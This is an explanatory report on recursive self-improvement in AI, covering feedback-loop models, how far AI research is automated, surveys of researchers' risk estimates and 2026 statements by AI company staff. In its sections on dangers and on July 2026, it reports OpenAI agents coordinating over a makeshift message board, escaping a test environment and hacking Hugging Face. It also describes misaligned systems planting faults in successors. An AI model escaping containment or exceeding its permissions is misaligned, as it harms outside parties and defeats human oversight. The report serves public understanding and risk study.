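# Public and expert opinion on whether to accept the risk of AI systems improving themselves

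## What it means for AI to improve itself, and what people are asked to accept

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same, with less human work each round. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase now means a rapid acceleration of AI progress that RSI would cause, with years of advances made in months or less.

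Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, was a thought experiment for decades. It has become a practical question because frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), now use their existing models for much of the work of making new ones. Some of their own scientists think humans could lose control of the result, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has called letting AI train itself "the ultimate risk". Researchers, company staff and the public have given opinions on whether to take that risk, but their answers are hard to interpret without some idea of what RSI would involve, how near it is and what could happen instead.

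There is no settled definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. RSI has already begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, and Anthropic adds that it may never happen. Someone could consistently welcome the AI-assisted development already under way and want to outlaw the fully autonomous kind.

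AI self-improvement is a matter of degree. An Anthropic essay describes five stages in the company's own history. Until 2023, staff wrote code by hand. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents (AI programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) edited whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, dated only "20XX", is "closing the loop", in which agents build and train the next model.

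*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers by who or what checks the improvement. In the first arrangement, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe the second arrangement, though practice inside AI companies may differ, since outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Chen and colleagues see the most serious safety concerns in closed loops that also rewrite the standard for what counts as an improvement.

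### The feedback loop and what could stop it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how AI could improve itself. Its authors include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. In this account, a company trains a model that can do part of the research and development (R&D) behind AI, then runs many copies of it as a large new research staff. The copies find better algorithms, training data and code, which make the next model more capable or cheaper to run. The same computer chips can then support a larger or more capable staff, and the cycle repeats. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while factories for better chips take years to build.

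Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tests, models used around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal a day's work by about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The comparison assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

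A bigger staff does not guarantee faster progress, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists have a standard way to express the contest. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ says how much additional researchers add when they work at the same time, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The outcome then depends on the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Below 1, progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and above 1 every doubling of software quality arrives sooner than the one before. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but the dividing line falls in the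 same place.)

Chan and colleagues report estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on the history of three subfields of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, advances that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

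That timeline starts only once AI has taken over all of the research, and the estimates are shaky. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for *r* extends well below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more computing power, which would make the true *r* lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would make *r* higher. Physical limits mean that *r* must eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

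Diminishing returns are one of four frictions in the paper, and the only one that *r* measures. Another is the supply of computing power and data. If testing a new idea requires experiments that grow as fast as the largest models, software advances alone cannot produce an explosion. It is unclear whether testing requires this. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. The stock of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. This is less of a limit in coding and mathematics, where a model can make its own attempts and check them automatically, but in biology progress mostly depends on laboratory results, which take time.

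Some tasks may also be hard to automate and hold up everything else. Anthropic already has a mild version of this problem, because its agents produce code faster than its people can review it. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks would remain unautomated or how much those tasks would matter.

Finally, some steps take time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. Ord gives this delay more weight than most modellers do. He shows that if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed minimum time, capabilities cannot approach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but he expects that phase to end when developers cannot shorten the cycle any further. The figure of a year and a half is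 best read as an estimate that assumes nothing else slows progress.

### How far automation has gone

The practical route to RSI is to automate AI research, with AI systems doing the coding, experiments and planning that produce new AI systems. Coding is the most automated part so far. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's R&D work by itself, with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

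OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

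None of this shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. The closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed how uncertain that number is, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

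The doubling warrants caution because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to redact the public version and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

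In informal polls, staff at Anthropic gave much higher numbers, guessing that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Even if the guess were accurate, the company's research as a whole would speed up by less, because it needs computing power as well as labour. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that people would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for R&D overall to go twice as fast.

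Humans still contribute mainly judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. In an experiment described in its essay, Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session astray, showed models the session up to that point and asked them for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. On another 127 moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

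Other evidence also points to limits in what current AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newest test suite, which includes the open-ended task of designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI systems' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

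People disagree about how long the gap will last. Anthropic suspects that models will acquire research taste as they have acquired other skills, and points out that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error anyway. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply, and that the discrepancy is growing. Both could be right if agents are improving quickly on clean problems and more slowly on messy ones. The date of full automation would then depend on how much of AI research is messy.

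### The choice

The case for going ahead is that it could speed up progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and new manufacturing technologies by years or decades. It could also accelerate safety research. But some research would still take time, and Anthropic observes in its essay that no amount of intelligence can reveal in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use.

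The best-known danger is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, is imperfect today. A misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass its faults on or plant them deliberately. Chan and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to separate security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident involved no self-improvement, but it shows agents getting past the kind of containment that automated research would depend on.

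A second danger is that society might not adapt in time, even if the systems kept following instructions. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. The third danger is concentrated power. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think the rest. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead over a rival would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

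A person who has taken all this in can give at least five answers.

| Answer | What happens to work on self-improving AI | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | Companies automate as fast as they can | No rules specific to RSI |
| Allow it under conditions | Work continues while stated safeguards hold | Outside audits, monitoring of research agents, human control of key decisions |
| Slow it ("pacing") | Capabilities keep rising, at a limited rate | A cap on capability gains per month |
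| Pause it | Work stops for a time | A halt at a set capability level until safety research catches up |
| Ban it | Work stops with no planned restart | A law against closing the loop |

Bans, pauses and conditions overlap. A ban that lifts once scientists agree the technology is safe works like a pause with no end date, and a strict enough condition can amount to a ban. Proposals also differ in what they cover. A pause on all frontier AI development would stop far more than recursive self-improvement, while a ban on closed loops would still let engineers use coding agents.

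Whether it is reasonable to accept the risk depends first on how likely a catastrophe is, but also on what a pause would change and what people expect to gain. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 5% if companies press on would vote differently on a pause if one believes it would cut the chance to 1% and the other believes less careful developers would carry on in secret and keep it at 5% or push it higher. Anthropic's position also depends on what other developers do. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe. The expected benefit can divide people just as sharply. Someone with an incurable illness may accept odds that a healthy person would refuse, and someone who expects cures to arrive a decade later anyway has less reason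 to gamble than someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is the only way to get them.

A company that let its AI systems improve themselves would be risking the lives of people outside the company, who can see only part of the evidence. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation, by contrast, risks her own life after a doctor has told her the odds. People can therefore think the odds of self-improving AI are acceptable and still object to a handful of firms taking the risk for everyone. Giving the decision to governments is also risky. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

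## What surveys of AI researchers have found

AI researchers know the technology better than almost anyone else affected by these decisions, although that does not make them good forecasters. Several teams have run large surveys of them since 2016. Nearly all the questions were about advanced AI in general. The biggest surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents took over most of the programming at Anthropic, so recursive self-improvement (RSI) was still largely hypothetical for respondents.

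The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the round held from 5 to 24 October 2023. The team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, and offered to pay them for taking part. The survey drew 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so the team could ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person.

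AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

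O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group of researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They randomly selected 99,516 people with AI papers in a public repository and emailed them between 20 June and 22 July 2024, without offering payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, from about 4% of the people invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents whose surveys were analysed, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and some apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects.

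The third survey is much smaller, but it is the one with questions directly about RSI. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

### Whether AI will speed up its own progress

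AI Impacts came closest to asking about recursive self-improvement in a question about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read a short version of the feedback-loop argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance" (41–60%) in both 2022 and 2023.

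Respondents answered two related questions more cautiously. Both concerned the period after the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after that point, and an 80% chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the median estimates were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial weight. Agreeing that an argument is "broadly correct" also commits a respondent to less than giving a probability for an event within two years.

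Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that such machines would arrive by 2047, and respondents in December 2024 gave the same chance by 2042. Both dates deserve little confidence, because the answers varied with the wording and form of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 2023 date was 2116 and the 2024 date was 2098. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

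AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier for AI researchers and later for the other three.

By October 2026, some respondents to Cybernews's survey (26.2%) said RSI already existed, while 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Only 2.9% said it would never come. Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as RSI. Under Cybernews's definition, a system must help create its successor but need not do so alone, which is closer to Ord's broad sense of RSI than to Anthropic's strict one.

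Cybernews also asked how plausible it is that self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* instead describes the 30.4% as finding the risk very credible if AI becomes able to improve itself. Someone could accept that conditional claim while doubting that self-improving AI will arrive in time to threaten anyone. The answers also can't be read as probabilities, because one person might call a 2% risk plausible while another might reserve the word for a risk closer to 50%.

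If Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the 95% margin of error on the 26.2% would be about eight points either way, so the true share of researchers who think RSI exists could be anywhere from 18% to 35%. The larger problem is that we don't know how representative the respondents are. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many people Cybernews invited, and researchers worried about RSI may have been more likely to reply. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September. The survey opened less than three weeks later, and this timing may also have affected the results. The answers are good evidence that more than a handful of researchers are concerned about RSI, but poor evidence of how large a share of the field they make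 up.

### How fast researchers want AI to go

In 2023 AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers split almost evenly:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

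Respondents had to assume that any change in the speed of AI progress would affect all projects equally, so they could set aside the worry that less careful developers would catch up. Even so, slightly more wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%). They agreed more about safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritise more highly. Many researchers evidently hoped to reduce the risks without slowing progress.

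The UCL team asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who disagreed could want anything from a little more testing before each release to a ban. Agreement was more common among the 51% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that matches or beats people at most tasks. Researchers who expect very capable AI therefore do not necessarily want to slow it down, and enthusiasm for the technology may well explain both their belief that AGI is inevitable and their support for fast development.

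Cybernews asked about frontier AI development in October 2026. Of the respondents, 39.2% favoured slowing down, 15.7% a temporary halt and 25.5% the current pace. The first two groups add up to 55%, consistent with the statement in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. However, "stopping" overstates support for a halt that was only temporary and that about 16 people chose. The majority is also uncertain, because random sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 45% and 65%.

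The 35% from 2023 and the 55% from 2026 are not directly comparable. AI Impacts asked what rate of progress would make people hopeful, with no option to pause, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems. The two also recruited respondents differently. Researchers may well have become less supportive of rapid progress, given how much happened between the surveys, but it is impossible to tell how much of the 20-point gap reflects a change in opinion.

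Researchers can want slower progress without being pessimistic about AI. In the UCL survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as equal and 9% saw more risks, Tech Brew reports. Only 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, so at least a quarter of all respondents thought the benefits greater but did not endorse maximum speed. Cybernews's respondents were gloomier, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

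None of these questions measures how much risk researchers think is worth taking. The closest is from a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which O'Donovan and colleagues discuss. In that survey, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But an unacceptable balance would be hard to defend, and the result doesn't show what balance the members would consider acceptable.

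Whether work on self-improving AI could go ahead under enforceable conditions depends partly on governments, and foreign policy experts doubt that governments will keep up. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of these experts to predict how AI and its governance would look in 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). Just 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI development, and more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. More than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, but Brandt and Segal consider such a deal unlikely.

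These forecasts are about frontier AI in general and come from people who mostly do not build it, so they are not evidence about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is dangerous. They matter to anyone who would accept RSI only under outside supervision because, if the experts are right, that supervision may begin only after the accident it was meant to prevent.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

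The most quoted result from AI Impacts is that the median researcher gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but the questions covered more than extinction. In 2023 every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

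| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row is odd because respondents asked about losing control of AI gave a higher median than those asked about all the ways AI advances could end or disempower humanity. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. One possible reason for the higher median is that a named cause makes a disaster easier to picture.

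The difference is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. The share who did was 47% under the second wording in the table and 51% under the third, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median.

Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, the median answer to the general question rose to 10%, from 5% a year earlier, with a mean of 18.3%. Across all three specific wordings, 26% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 25%, and 51% gave at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% in 2023 was about 47%, weighting each wording by the number of people who answered it. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but the doubled median exaggerates the change.

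None of the four questions mentions self-improvement, but the one about control comes closest to the danger people associate with it. Other answers suggest why researchers take that danger seriously but don't regard it as certain. AI Impacts listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, several of them connected with loss of control. The median respondent gave ten of them at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to gain power, which is central to many arguments that AI could cause human extinction. On another question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

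In 2023, 68% of respondents nonetheless considered good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. AI Impacts did not ask whether respondents thought this risk was worth accepting.

### Whether the question creates the worry

Critics have disputed these figures since they appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Tim van Erven and others say the AI Impacts survey inflates concern about extinction. Some critics also object to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has made extinction risk a priority. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that a complaint about who runs it is hard to answer, but pointed out that she had written a piece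 on the arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to the method. They argue that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and excludes the views of anyone who thinks of the risks in other terms. There is some evidence that such estimates are unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

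Grace replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, including to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described its topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Few respondents can have been committed campaigners either, since only 10.3% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

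Another result supports her on this point. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people how far others' concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A sample made up mostly of alarmed researchers would be very unlikely to answer this way.

Her best evidence comes from people who had thought little about the subject and had discussed it a few times at most. Their median estimate for the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the same as everyone else's, which makes it very unlikely that activists produced the result. But it also gives the critics an argument, because someone who cannot remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines may have made up a number on the spot to answer the question.

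Grace doubts that respondents entered 5% when they meant a minuscule chance, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would more naturally enter 0 or 1. She adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, so reflection does not seem to reduce concern. This is limited evidence, because people who already find the risk serious are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

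She also concedes some weaknesses. Most of the people invited never took part, and comparing their age, sex or country with those of respondents can't fully show whether their opinions differ. Because the question also mentioned disempowerment, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. In her view the forecasts are rough guesses whose main use is to disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and it hardly matters for that purpose whether the true median is 3% or 10%.

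The UCL team instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose harms come mainly from how people use it. Only 1.6% worried about the speed of AI development, and 1.0% worried about it slowing down.

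The 3.4% figure depends heavily on how the team defined its categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. The UCL team acknowledges in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete, since more respondents were worried about control or alignment, and that the coding involved subjective judgement.

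A bigger problem is that the question allows only one answer. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most of them pay for fire insurance. Similarly, someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity in the next century may still name misinformation, because it is happening now. The UCL result counts only the people who put existential risk first, so it doesn't show how many others consider it serious. Nor does the AI Impacts question show how many people would have brought up extinction without a prompt.

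The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows both patterns. It gave respondents eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Yet researchers from the same pool gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% or 10%.

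Cybernews's respondents answered similarly three years later. Asked for the biggest AI risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Yet more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, Alliancy reports, and nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. So at least some of those who chose misuse or structural effects must also have taken the risk from self-improving AI seriously.

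## What people at AI companies have said in public

In 2026 hundreds of people who build frontier AI gave their views under their own names, rather than as anonymous respondents to someone else's survey questions. They often discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) or the automation of AI research, which the large surveys barely covered. Because only people who wanted to speak did so, readers can't tell from their statements how common a view is among company staff. But readers can compare what a company's leaders asked for with what the company then did.

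### Anthropic's June essay

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the essay with the figures on automated coding. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, write that slowing AI down to gain time would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want the world to have the option, which means building ways for developers to check that rivals elsewhere have really stopped or slowed. Anthropic promised to research such checks and talk with policymakers, civil society and other AI companies.

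For a pause to be credible, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Favaro and Clark think verifying a pause would be harder than verifying nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its ingredients have ordinary uses, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Verification regimes for weapons took decades to build, and they believe there is less time for AI.

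Anthropic says it could pause alone immediately. The company thinks this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing.

Many later statements by company staff rely on the same argument, which counts the lead that a pausing company would lose but leaves out the influence it might have on its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses that influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. If so, a pause by a leading company might lead its competitors to pause too. Amodei adds that a company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, and a company that stopped for long would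 soon fall behind. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause of a year than against one of a few weeks.

### July: a standards body and a letter

In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposed that the US government help launch a standards body to develop benchmarks for AI risk and evaluate new language models before their developers release them broadly (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. The proposal covers new models in general and would do less about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, and a test just before release would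 come after that research had begun.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. The incident prompted many of the statements that followed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, but reports that even he was rattled. He said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new capabilities.

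That podcast appeared on 28 July, the day more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

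The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks this is why so many could sign (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not have to believe that the time to act had come, or accept any particular view of how bad the outcome might be, so a signature is weak evidence of how much risk the signer would accept.

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That number doesn't show what share of staff agree, because someone who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their job or never seen the letter.

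The seniority of the signatories is more striking than their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. These people say that competition prevents them from slowing down, but they have some control over how fast their companies go.

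Seventy of the first-day signatories added public comments, and some disagree with each other. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes governance won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Leo Gao of OpenAI is much more alarmed and writes of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a comment published in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

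The employers were more guarded. Gold reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta, whose AI chief scientist had signed, declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

### September: resignations and a call to slow down

In September, Chan and colleagues published a more academic statement, a paper on the intelligence explosion. Scientists from directly competing companies wrote it with outside academics, and all put their names to one account of the feedback loop and its dangers. The July letter had contained a plain request for government support, but Chan and colleagues were warier of state power and warned that a government might favour one company.

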